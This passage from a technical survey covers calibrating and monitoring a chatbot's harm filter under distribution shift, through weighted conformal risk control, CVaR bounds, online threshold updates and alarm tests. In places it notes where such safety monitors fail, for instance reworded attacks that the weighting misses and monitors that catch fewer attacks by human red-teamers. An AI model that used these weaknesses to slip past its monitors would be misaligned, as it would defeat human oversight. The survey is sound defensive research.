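In the example, 100 prompts have a weight of 5.5 and 900 have a weight of 0.5. The average squared weight is 3.25, so n_eff is 1,000/3.25, or about 308. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) also concludes that the average squared weight determines the main part of the calibration noise for prediction intervals under a known shift.

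Even this figure can be too optimistic for rare failures. If only teenagers' prompts can fail and none of the 100 in the calibration set did, their failure rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence. The overall rate in deployment could then be 1.6%, which is higher than the limit of about 1% that 308 failure-free prompts would suggest.

The company rarely knows the weights exactly, but it can estimate them with the classifier from the previous section, which tells calibration prompts from deployment prompts. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). A prompt with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

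Aldirawi and colleagues show that, at any fixed λ, errors in these weights change the weighted mean loss by at most B times their average absolute size. With B = 1, an average error of 0.05 could therefore add 0.05 to the risk, five times a target of 0.01. Capping large weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate. When the loss is not monotone, their correction for searching over many settings also grows in proportion to W. With 10,000 cases and 100 settings, the correction is 0.018 at W = 1 and 0.09 at W = 5.

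Reweighting cannot reveal a failure type that never occurs in the calibration data, because zero observed failures contribute zero at any weight. If the company knew that a kind of prompt was absent from the calibration distribution, such a prompt would get infinite weight and the rule would block every draft. In practice the classifier gives the prompt a finite weight, and a reworded attack that looks like an ordinary question gets a weight close to 1.

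### Weighting with a stated confidence

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* adds likelihood ratios to the random-weight method of Snell and Griffiths. In each draw, the computer multiplies every case's weight, including the imaginary case's, by an independent random number from an exponential distribution, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The imaginary case has a loss of B and the average deployment weight. The company then accepts or rejects each λ as before.

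The table gives the share of trials in which the true or measured risk exceeded a target of 0.1. All the weighted methods estimated their weights with a classifier.

| Method | Simulated regression | Wealth estimates for new countries | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and Griffiths, unweighted | 92.3% | 29.0% | 100% |
| Bates and colleagues, unweighted | 85.2% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Weighted conformal risk control | 42.8% | 18.7% | 45.0% |
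| Weighted Bayesian method | 5.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

Weighted conformal risk control kept average risk below 0.1 in all three tests, as it guarantees. The unweighted methods were designed to meet their targets with 95% confidence, but failed because they estimated risk for the wrong population. More data made this worse. In a fourth test, with a target of 0.4, the method of Bates and colleagues exceeded the target in 5.7% of trials with 10 calibration cases and in every trial with 250. Its safety margin was large enough to offset the effect of the shift in most trials with 10 cases, but shrank as the data grew. With 10 cases, the weighted Bayesian method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials.

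The clothing test also shows how a bad classifier can go unnoticed. When the classifier was given only the image model's raw class probabilities, without summaries such as their entropy, it failed to detect much of the shift and gave the cases nearly equal weights. The weighted Bayesian method then exceeded the target in 28% of trials, although the effective sample size stayed at about 80% of n. A low effective sample size is therefore a useful warning, but the figure may be high only because the classifier missed the shift.

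The paper proves a bound on the deployed risk that allows for such errors. The bound exceeds α by an amount that includes sampling error and the weight error multiplied by a measure of how much the expected loss varies between prompts. Wrong weights therefore add nothing to the bound if every kind of prompt has the same expected loss. Another term covers changes in the losses of a given prompt, and the company can estimate it only from newly labelled deployment cases. The bound also requires that the weights be estimated on data separate from the calibration set and that the calibration cases be i.i.d.

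*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a frequentist high-confidence bound with a margin based on the sum of the squared weights. One version holds for all sample sizes at once, so a company can recalibrate as ratings arrive. Another is tighter but holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

### Correcting a tail bound

All these corrections bound the mean. For tail risk, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues extended quantile-based bounds to shifted inputs in *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), which addresses the choice among candidate system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. They use importance weights to build a high-confidence bound on the whole loss distribution in deployment, then derive bounds on VaR and CVaR from it, as in the method of Snell and colleagues. In their 2025 paper on tail risk, Chen and colleagues only suggest that reweighting could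 correct their CVaR estimate for a shift in prompts.

Such bounds need a large effective sample. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), which weights past cases to follow drift, gives a margin for a weighted loss distribution when no drift has occurred. It resembles the DKW margin, with the effective sample size n_eff in place of n. At n_eff = 308 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.126. This is larger than the 0.1 probability covered by the worst 10% of cases, so it could not support a useful bound on CVaR at β = 0.9.

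To get a marginal guarantee, the company can apply the weighted rule to the transformed loss that Yeh and colleagues use for CVaR. By the same argument as before, this bounds the CVaR in deployment.

The cap on the transformed loss makes a CVaR target harder to meet for unusual prompts, which have large weights. With β = 0.95 and t = 0.1, the cap is 18.1. If the calibration weights sum to 1,000 and no calibration loss exceeds 0.1, a CVaR target of 0.2 can be met only for prompts with a weight of at most 5.6. The teenagers' prompts have a weight of 5.5, just under this limit.

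### Giving recent or similar cases more weight

Often the company knows only that last week's prompts resemble today's more than last year's do. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, let it choose a weight v_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration case. The imaginary case has weight 1, and the company deploys the largest λ for which

(v₁L₁(λ) + … + v_nL_n(λ) + B)/(v₁ + … + v_n + 1) ≤ α.

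These weights express a judgement about relevance and don't correct the shift exactly, so the guarantee has an extra term. The expected loss is at most

α + B × Σ v_i d_i/(v₁ + … + v_n + 1),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and the company loses nothing in validity by weighting.

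This bound avoids both problems of the unweighted bound in the previous section. First, it averages the distances instead of adding them. For 999 independent cases, each at a distance of 0.01 from the new one, the excess is at most about 0.02B with equal weights, compared with 9.99B with the unweighted bound. Second, it accounts for dependence, because its distances measure the effect of swapping cases. In the cycle of steadily improving attacks, swapping the newest prompt with an earlier one breaks the pattern, so the distances are close to 1 and the bound correctly gives no assurance.

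The company usually can't compute the distances, so it has to choose the weights by judgement. Minimizing the extra term alone would set every weight to 0 and leave only the imaginary case. Farinhas and colleagues therefore also reward spreading the weights out, which makes them fall exponentially with distance. For data that drift steadily, the k-th most recent case gets a weight of ρᵏ. They use ρ = 0.99 in a simulated time series. In a question-answering task, they instead weight calibration questions by their similarity to the new one.

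For rare failures, ρ = 0.99 discounts old cases too quickly. The weights never sum to more than 99, so the padding is at least B/100. With B = 1, the company cannot reach a target below 0.01, however much data it has. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires ρ of at least 0.9999, which gives old cases much more influence.

Suppose prompts are independent and their distribution drifts by a total variation distance of at most 1% per 1,000 prompts. With a long history, no choice of ρ brings the sum of the padding and the bound on the drift term below about 0.009. To reduce that sum to 1 in 10,000, the drift would have to be about one in a million per 1,000 prompts.

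*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) applies weights to VaR that favour past days with market conditions like today's. The weights can tighten the limit before losses occur, while online methods adjust it after a loss exceeds it. According to the paper, its method lacks the long-run guarantee that online methods have.

### CVaR as protection against an unknown shift

The company may not know which prompts will become more common, but may be willing to assume that none will become more than ten times as probable. A bound on CVaR at level 0.9 then limits the mean loss under any shift that satisfies this assumption.

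To see why, let q be the unknown likelihood ratio of each case. It averages 1 over the calibration distribution, and we assume that it never exceeds 1/(1 − β). The mean loss after the shift is E[qL], and for any t,

E[qL] = t + E[q(L − t)] ≤ t + E[(L − t)₊]/(1 − β).

Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives the CVaR. A shift reaches this value exactly when it gives the worst 1 − β share of cases a ratio of 1/(1 − β) and all others a ratio of 0. CVaR at level β is therefore the largest mean loss that any shift within the limit can produce. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) uses this *dual form* to train regression models on data from several environments, so that large shifts in a few of them count more.

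System B, which has a loss of 1 in 1% of cases and 0.04 in the rest, has a mean loss of 0.0496 and a CVaR of 0.136 at level 0.9. The worst shift makes total failures ten times as common, which raises the mean loss to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136. System A always loses 0.05, so reweighting the cases can't change its mean. So even a company that cares only about average harm has a reason to bound CVaR if it expects its users to change.

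A bound on CVaR also bounds the mean under all these shifts at once, with the same type of guarantee, whether high-confidence or marginal.

### Calibrating at a stricter tail level

To keep CVaR itself bounded after a shift, the company can calibrate at a higher tail level. Suppose no case becomes more than w times as probable. CVaR at β in deployment is the largest mean under a further reweighting by at most 1/(1 − β). Together, the two reweightings change any case's probability by a factor of at most w/(1 − β). CVaR at β in deployment is therefore no higher than CVaR at β′ in calibration, where

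1 − β′ = (1 − β)/w.

For β = 0.95 and w = 5, the company calibrates at β′ = 0.99. The same rule works for VaR, because the shift multiplies the probability of exceeding any given loss by at most w.

The stricter level needs more data. The table shows the lowest CVaR at β = 0.95 that the marginal method can certify in deployment when every calibration loss is 0, t is 0 and B is 1.

| Largest likelihood ratio, w | Calibration level β′ | With 1,000 cases | With 10,000 cases |
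|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.999 | About 1 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.9999 | 1 | About 1 |

The rule is pessimistic because it assumes that the shift falls on exactly the cases with the highest losses. It can also be too optimistic, because the company has to guess w. Past changes in the mix of topics help with the guess, but a topic that doubles in frequency can contain a type of attack that becomes 100 times as common. The limit must hold for prompts, replies and ratings together, so a model update or a stricter team of raters can violate it.

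The rule doesn't account for cases that had zero probability in calibration. These cases add to the CVaR as in the previous section, so at β = 0.95 a 1% share of them can raise it by another 0.2. A company that can't justify any value of w may prefer an online method like Chen and colleagues', which doesn't need w.

### Limiting other distances

*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) limits the shift by assuming that the true cumulative distribution differs from the estimated one by at most ℓ in the harmful direction, rather than by setting a maximum likelihood ratio. It makes its VaR and CVaR bounds robust to this shift by replacing the tail share ε with ε − ℓ, whereas the stricter-level rule divides the tail share.

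For the chatbot, a limit of this kind allows entirely new failures, as long as they make up at most a share ℓ of cases. In the worst case, the losses in the top ℓ of the distribution all equal B. The DKW band treats its margin the same way. With β = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.01, a system whose worst 5% of cases all lose 0.1 could reach a CVaR of 0.28 after the shift.

Another option is to limit the average squared likelihood ratio. The χ² divergence is this average minus 1, so it also determines the effective sample size. If the calibration failure rate is p, a shift of size χ² can raise it to at most

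p + √(χ² × p(1 − p)).

A distance that averages over all cases can be small even when rare cases become much more common. For example, if the failure rate p is 1 in 10,000, a shift with χ² = 0.01 can raise it to 11 in 10,000. Reweighting for this shift would still reduce the effective sample size by only about 1%.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far cases must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It suits small changes such as slight rewordings. If moving a case by one unit changes its loss by at most K, a shift of distance r changes the mean loss by at most Kr and the CVaR by at most Kr/(1 − β). A filter with a sharp threshold doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny rewording can move a harmful draft's score from just above λ to just below it, which raises the loss from 0 to 1.

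Knowing the direction of a shift can make the bounds less pessimistic. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) takes the calibration mean and adds the largest increase that any shift in an allowed set could cause. It shrinks this set by requiring the likelihood ratio to follow a given ordering of the cases. For example, a company might assume that more aggressive prompts will become relatively more common. The paper notes that the bounds can help an operator choose among candidate settings, but it deals with the mean and assumes that only the inputs shift.

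### When the new model causes the shift

The company itself changes the distribution of replies when it retrains its chatbot. It can calculate the likelihood ratios because it can compute the probability of any reply under both the old and new models. *Conformal Policy Control* uses these ratios to decide how far a new model may depart from an old one that the company already considers safe. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action, such as each possible reply to a prompt.

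Let π₀ be the safe policy and π₁ the new one. The method puts a cap b on how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the safe one. The constrained policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), b × π₀(a)).

A very small b reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy.

Suppose the old chatbot gives a bold answer to a prompt 10% of the time and a cautious answer otherwise, while the new one gives each answer half the time. With b = 2, the formula gives 0.2 for the bold answer and 0.5 for the cautious one. After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the constrained chatbot gives the bold answer 29% of the time. If 1 bold answer in 10 is harmful and cautious ones never are, the failure rate is 1% for the old chatbot, 2.9% for the constrained one and 5% for the new one.

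To produce such replies, the company can sample from the new model until it accepts one. It accepts each reply a with probability b × π₀(a)/π₁(a), or always if this exceeds 1. When b is small, the company rejects fewer replies if it samples from the old model instead and accepts each with probability π₁(a)/(b × π₀(a)), again capped at 1.

The company calibrates b on rated replies from the safe model, so it doesn't need ratings of the constrained policy's replies. Starting from the smallest b, it weights each reply by how much more probable the reply is under the constrained policy than under the safe model. It adds an imaginary failure with the largest weight a new reply could have, then computes the weighted average failure rate. It repeats this with larger values of b and stops just before the average first exceeds α.

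The method changes the distribution of replies and leaves the loss of each reply alone, so the usual proof from monotone losses doesn't apply. The guarantee instead bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where s limits the average relative change in b when the company replaces one calibration case. This term matters for rare failures. With B = 1 and α = 0.01, a value of s = 0.05 allows an expected loss of almost 0.06.

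The guarantee also assumes exact weights. With several rounds of new policies, these take too long to compute, so the experiments approximate them and estimate the largest weight from samples. The safe policy must be able to produce every reply that the new one can, and the distribution of prompts must stay the same. If users ask different questions because the new model is better, the company has to recalibrate.

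In one experiment, a policy chose which records to label next for regression models trained on three datasets. The policy tended to choose uncertain records, which often violated an artificial constraint. The method kept the violation rate at its target of 0.2 while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than with an unconstrained policy.

Another experiment used a small language model to improve sequences in test problems that imitate protein design. Without control, more than 80% of the sequences it proposed were eventually infeasible. With α above 0.6, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled ones, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

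A third experiment, on medical questions, tested the paper's related method for losses that are not monotone. A filter removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's answers, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. The method kept this share at or below every target tested. It retained at least as many true claims as either Learn then Test or making each loss monotone, and often many more.

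These targets are far above the rates at which catastrophes matter, and the method bounds only the mean. However, its cap can provide the w for the stricter-level rule. If the company accepts at least a share ψ of the new model's draws for every prompt, no reply becomes more than b/ψ times as probable as under the safe policy. With the example's b = 2 and ψ = 0.7, w is about 2.9. If the prompts stay the same, a CVaR bound at level 0.99 for the old model then gives the same bound at level 0.971, approximately, for the constrained model.

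## Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

Most of the corrections in the previous section require some knowledge of the shift, such as likelihood ratios or a limit on them. Without such knowledge, the company can still rate replies after launch and adjust λ based on the ratings. This gives a long-run guarantee without assuming anything about where the prompts come from.

### Correcting λ after each reply

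Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced this approach for prediction sets. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, makes the next set of plausible answers larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a hit. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extended it to any bounded loss and to decisions such as a robot's route. For the chatbot filter, the rule after round t is

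λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(α − L_t),

where L_t is the loss in that round and η is the step size. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a harmless reply raises λ by 0.0005 and a total failure lowers it by 0.0495. One failure therefore cancels 99 harmless replies, which is the ratio that the target permits.

Adding up the changes over T rounds gives a telescoping sum, in which every λ except the first and last cancels:

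average loss = α + (λ₁ − λ_{T+1})/(ηT).

The average can exceed α by much only if λ has fallen a long way, and the filter prevents that. Once λ reaches 0, no draft passes, the loss is 0 and λ rises again. Each step is smaller than η, so λ never falls below −η, and

average loss ≤ α + (λ₁/η + 1)/T.

Starting from λ₁ = 0.5, the excess is at most 11/T, or 0.0011 after 10,000 replies. The proof requires a safe setting, but the prompts don't have to be independent, exchangeable or stationary, and the loss doesn't even have to rise with λ. Lekeufack and colleagues allow the safe setting up to K rounds to take effect, because a robot may need several time steps to move away from a pedestrian. K then replaces the 1 in the bound.

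During a quiet period, λ can rise above the highest machine score, even though every draft already passes at that level. After 100,000 harmless replies, λ would be above 50, and the filter would need about 1,000 complete failures before it blocked anything. The company can avoid this by capping λ at 1. The bound still holds because the cap only lowers λ. With the cap, the bound also applies to any m consecutive replies in the record, whose total loss is at most 0.01m + 21.

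The step size determines how quickly λ reacts. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowded area, and it collided with pedestrians when the step was too small. Too large a step makes λ swing between strict and lax. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to forecast stock volatility with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage over two-year windows stayed near the target, while the fixed method's coverage strayed far from it, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. Their main figure shows four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

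### Why the rule does not extend to CVaR

Neither method needs stationary data, but both need linearity, meaning that the risk must be an average of per-round terms, because the telescoping sum adds one term per round. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) describes online conformal prediction as driving such an average to zero, although the individual terms don't have to shrink.

CVaR has no such terms, because how much one loss contributes depends on all the others. Suppose β is 0.99 and the company looks back over 1,000 rounds, so the tail holds the ten worst losses. If ten early losses are 0.3 and the rest are 0, the CVaR is 0.3. If ten later losses are 1 instead of 0, the CVaR is 1 and the early losses no longer count. The company could not have known in the early rounds how much each loss of 0.3 would add to the CVaR.

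Fixing the tail cut-off in advance solves this problem. The cut-off is the t of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, written c here because t now counts rounds. The company applies the update rule to the transformed loss of Yeh and colleagues, c + (L − c)₊/(1 − β), with c between 0 and α. The average of this surrogate is never below the CVaR of the realised losses, so the CVaR stays at or below

α + (λ₁/η + 1/(1 − β))/T.

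As in offline calibration, a c far from the VaR makes the filter too strict, and the VaR may change during deployment.

A moving cut-off could follow the VaR, but it can also make the average surrogate smaller than the CVaR. For example, if losses alternate between 0 and 1 and the cut-off happens to match each loss, then each surrogate equals the loss. The average surrogate is therefore 0.5, while the CVaR is 1 at any β of 0.5 or more.

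### Rockafellar–Uryasev conformal inference

The 2026 method of Chen and colleagues learns the cut-off during deployment and limits how far the average surrogate can fall below the CVaR. If λ and the losses both run from 0 to 1, the cut-off starts at 0.5 and each round has four steps:

1. The company deploys λ_t and rates the loss L_t.
2. It computes the surrogate loss, S_t = c_t + (L_t − c_t)₊/(1 − β).
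3. The outer update changes the threshold: λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(S_t − α), where γ is the step size.
4. The inner update chooses the next cut-off. It takes the c between 0 and 1 that minimizes the sum of c + (L_s − c)₊/(1 − β) over all rounds s so far, plus a penalty of √q_t × (c − 0.5)².

For β of at least 0.5, q starts at β²/(1 − β)². It grows by 1 after a loss at or below the cut-off and by β²/(1 − β)² after a larger one. The penalty stops the cut-off from changing sharply in early rounds. Because the penalty grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, the sum eventually outweighs it and the cut-off tends towards the VaR of the losses so far.

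Suppose β is 0.85, α is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and the cut-off has reached 0.05. A loss of 0 and a loss of 0.04 both give a surrogate of 0.05, so λ rises by 0.0025 either way. A loss of 0.5 gives a surrogate of 0.05 + 0.45/0.15 = 3.05, and λ falls by about 0.15. At the start, when the cut-off is above α, λ falls even if every reply is harmless. This lasts five harmless rounds at β = 0.85 and about 80 at β = 0.99.

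The proof first shows that the average surrogate exceeds α by at most a term of order 1/√T, and then that the CVaR of the realised losses exceeds the average surrogate by at most √q_T/(4T), which is also of order 1/√T. For the mean, the excess shrinks faster, as 1/T. Chen and colleagues call the slower rate for CVaR the "price of nonlinearity". But the bound for CVaR with a fixed cut-off also shrinks as 1/T, so the slower rate actually comes from learning the cut-off.

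### How many rounds the bound requires

The leading term of the bound on the average surrogate is about C₁/√T. For β of at least 0.5,

C₁ = β/(1 − β) × (3/4 + 1/(4(1 − β))).

The table shows how many rounds this term takes to fall to 0.1. The last column gives the rounds needed for the same excess with a fixed cut-off, starting from λ = 1 with a step of 0.05.

| Tail level β | C₁ | Rounds, learned cut-off | Rounds, fixed cut-off |
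|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13.7 | About 19,000 | About 270 |
| 0.99 | About 2,550 | About 650 million | About 1,200 |
| 0.999 | About 250,000 | About 6.3 trillion | About 10,200 |

If the target is 0.1, an excess of 0.1 still allows a CVaR of 0.2. With a learned cut-off, moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% requires nearly 10,000 times as many rounds. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of 2.5 billion messages a day, 6.3 trillion rounds would take almost seven years, and every round would need a rating.

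These are worst-case figures for every possible sequence of losses, so the method may converge much faster in practice. A better proof might also lower them. Chen and colleagues show that on some sequences, any rule for learning the cut-off has an average surrogate noticeably above that of the best fixed cut-off. At β = 0.99, however, this unavoidable gap falls to 0.1 after only about 1,600 rounds.

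### Tests on toxic replies and a portfolio

Chen and colleagues tested the method on replies by Llama 3.2-3B to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. As in their 2025 experiment, the toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for human raters, and a skewed version of it supplied the machine scores. The sampling of replies stayed the same in one regime, increasingly favoured replies with high machine scores in another, and added random jumps to this trend in a third. The main results use β = 0.85 and a CVaR target of 0.1, and exclude the first 100 rounds.

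The realised CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three regimes, with larger fluctuations in the two that shifted. In the unchanging regime it approached the target from above, so early losses exceeded the target even after the omitted rounds. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used their 2025 offline method to set a fixed threshold from the first 1,000 samples. The CVaR with this threshold stayed well below the target, so the fixed filter was safe but blocked more than necessary.

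The fixed filter was too strict even without a shift, so a failure to adapt cannot be the only reason for its strictness. The simulated shifts were also fairly easy to handle, because they favoured replies with high machine scores, which a strict filter blocks anyway. A harder test would favour harmful replies with low machine scores.

The second test split money between the S&P 500 stock index and ten-year US Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. λ was the fraction of the money in stocks, the loss was the negative of the day's return, and the CVaR target was 0.01 at β = 0.85. Over rolling 180-day windows, the CVaR stayed near the target and rose modestly around the dot-com crash, in 2008 and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The method reduced the fraction in stocks during each crisis.

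The paper's main text describes the fixed portfolio as overly conservative in both 1991–2001 and 2009–2018. But the appendix reports that the portfolio's CVaR eventually exceeded the target in the first period, and that it rose dramatically in 2008 and after COVID-19. The increases during these crises are the best evidence in either test that a fixed setting can become unsafe.

The theorem does not strictly cover the portfolio, because it assumes that some setting achieves the lowest possible loss, and even a portfolio of bonds can lose money. Even if the theorem applied, the leading term in its guarantee after 35 years of trading days would be about 0.15 times the range of possible losses, far above the target. The good result therefore shows how the method behaved on these data, and the guarantee explains little of it.

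### Failures come before corrections

The main objection to all these methods is that they respond only to losses that have already happened. If the first failure is a catastrophe, lowering λ afterwards does not undo it. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is retrospective.

With a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and yes/no losses, the rule raises λ toward riskier values after every harmless reply and lowers it only after a failure, because a failure is the only evidence that λ is too high. This may be acceptable for rude replies, but not for a harm that must never happen.

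The company can reduce the danger by capping λ at the threshold it calibrated before launch. Because the loss never falls as λ rises, the filter is then at least as safe as the calibrated one, so the offline guarantee still holds if the calibration data represent deployment. If they don't, the long-run bound still applies to the mean, and also to CVaR if the company uses a fixed cut-off. However, the company can no longer loosen the filter past that threshold when traffic becomes milder.

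Constant correction also keeps the true miss rate from settling, even when the data distribution has not shifted. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses this for prediction sets. With a step of 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, adaptive conformal inference keeps the total number of misses within 21 of its target. Over a million i.i.d. cases with a 1% target, a perfectly calibrated threshold would average 10,000 misses, with a standard deviation of about 100. To stay within 21, the rule has to tighten when chance produces too many misses and loosen when it produces too few.

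Gui and colleagues prove that any method whose long-run error shrinks faster than 1/√T must lose some accuracy on i.i.d. data. If the error shrinks at 1/√T or slower, a method can match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on such data, up to a constant factor. Their method does this by using the ordinary conformal threshold and overriding it only when the running total would otherwise leave the permitted range.

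### Missing, late and unreliable ratings

The basic update rules need the loss in every round, which is unrealistic if people do the rating. A company can instead rate a random share p of its replies, divide each rated loss by p and count the others as 0. These adjusted losses are correct on average, so the bound on the mean holds in expectation, with 1/p in place of 1. But the corrections become much larger. At p = 1% and η = 0.05, one discovered failure lowers λ by about 5, and at a target of 0.01 the filter then blocks every draft for thousands of replies. A smaller step avoids this but makes the filter slower to react. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a method for prediction sets that keeps its long-run coverage when labels arrive only intermittently.

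Some deployed outputs never get a label. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that either handles an input or passes it to a human, where the right answer is known only if a human sees the input. Over T rounds, the method requests labels on a randomly chosen share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10,000 in a million. Expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most a term of order T^(−1/3). With 100 candidate thresholds and a million rounds, the bound allows a shortfall of about 5 percentage points, which is far too much for rare failures. The guarantee also assumes that an adversary fixes all the inputs in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who respond to the filter.

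When ratings arrive late, λ stays unchanged while harm continues. If ratings take a day and the chatbot sends a million replies a day, another million go out before the first correction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that what matters is whether late feedback is still informative about the case the system now has to predict. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that an operator may be unable to track every output until its label arrives, and treats choosing which ones to track as part of the method.

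Ratings can also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies this problem for prediction sets. The update rule cannot correct for failures that an automated judge misses.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* keeps the threshold fixed, which avoids the need for live labels, and acts while the model is still writing. An external model scores the unfinished text, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score below the threshold. With its false-alarm rate controlled, the monitor flagged wrong solutions to mathematics problems about halfway through on average. In tests on harmful text, it caught nearly all cases with a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard on a set of conversations with human attackers. Such a monitor can stop some harm before it is complete, but its guarantee again depends on representative calibration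 data.

### Recalibrating as ratings accumulate

A company that keeps collecting ratings may want to recompute its calibrated threshold every week. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* proves that if the threshold is recomputed after every new case, the usual margins for a fixed sample size will almost surely let the true risk exceed α infinitely often. With the paper's own margin, the probability that the true risk never exceeds α is at least 1 − δ.

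The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log n/n), and the paper proves that no valid margin can shrink faster. At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the method needs at least 575 cases to certify any threshold, even if all the losses are 0. The exact binomial bound for a fixed sample needs about 230. With 10,000 cases, the anytime method allows a total loss of about 64, compared with 86 for the binomial bound.

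This guarantee is about the mean and requires i.i.d. cases or known likelihood ratios. It applies to a company that recalibrates repeatedly on growing data, but not to one whose users change in unknown ways.

### Raising an alarm

The company can also leave λ alone and test continuously whether the risk has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute a lower confidence bound on the average loss in deployment. Their test raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the earlier average loss by more than a set tolerance. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the test runs. The test ignores harmless shifts, unlike a classifier built to detect any difference between old and new prompts. It can also use labels that arrive late or for only some cases.

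*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test as a bet against the claim that the filter is safe. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each rated reply multiplies it by 1 + b(L − α), where b is the size of the bet. If the expected loss never exceeds α, the wealth cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The company raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/δ. The update rule for λ adds up the same differences between loss and target, but uses them to move the threshold.

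For a target of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and b = 4, a harmless reply multiplies the wealth by 0.96 and a total failure by 4.96. If the failure rate is 5% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 70 rated replies. Rarer failures take longer to detect. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and the best bet, detecting a tenfold increase takes about 2,100 rated replies and detecting a doubling takes about 78,000.

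A long safe period delays the alarm because it reduces the test's wealth. If the filter first runs for 1,000 replies at a rate of 0.005, half the permitted 0.01, the wealth typically falls to about e^(−33), and a later jump to 0.05 takes roughly 860 replies to detect instead of 70. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test in every round and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. This reacts faster, but a false alarm may eventually occur, so the relevant measure becomes the average time until one does.

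These tests monitor the mean, but a company that bounded CVaR with a fixed cut-off can run them on the surrogate loss. An alarm then means that the average surrogate loss has exceeded α, so it no longer guarantees that CVaR is below the target, although CVaR may still be below it.

An alarm does not provide a new threshold. Timans and colleagues monitor many thresholds in parallel, but the false-alarm guarantee applies to each one separately and does not cover switching repeatedly to whichever still looks safe. The company therefore needs a fallback, such as blocking every draft or returning to an earlier model, until it has calibrated again. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies a similar alarm to AI agents that search for information and use tools. The operator can check the alarm after each search or tool call. An alarm can stop the agent, send the case to a human or make the agent search again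 before it gives a risky answer.
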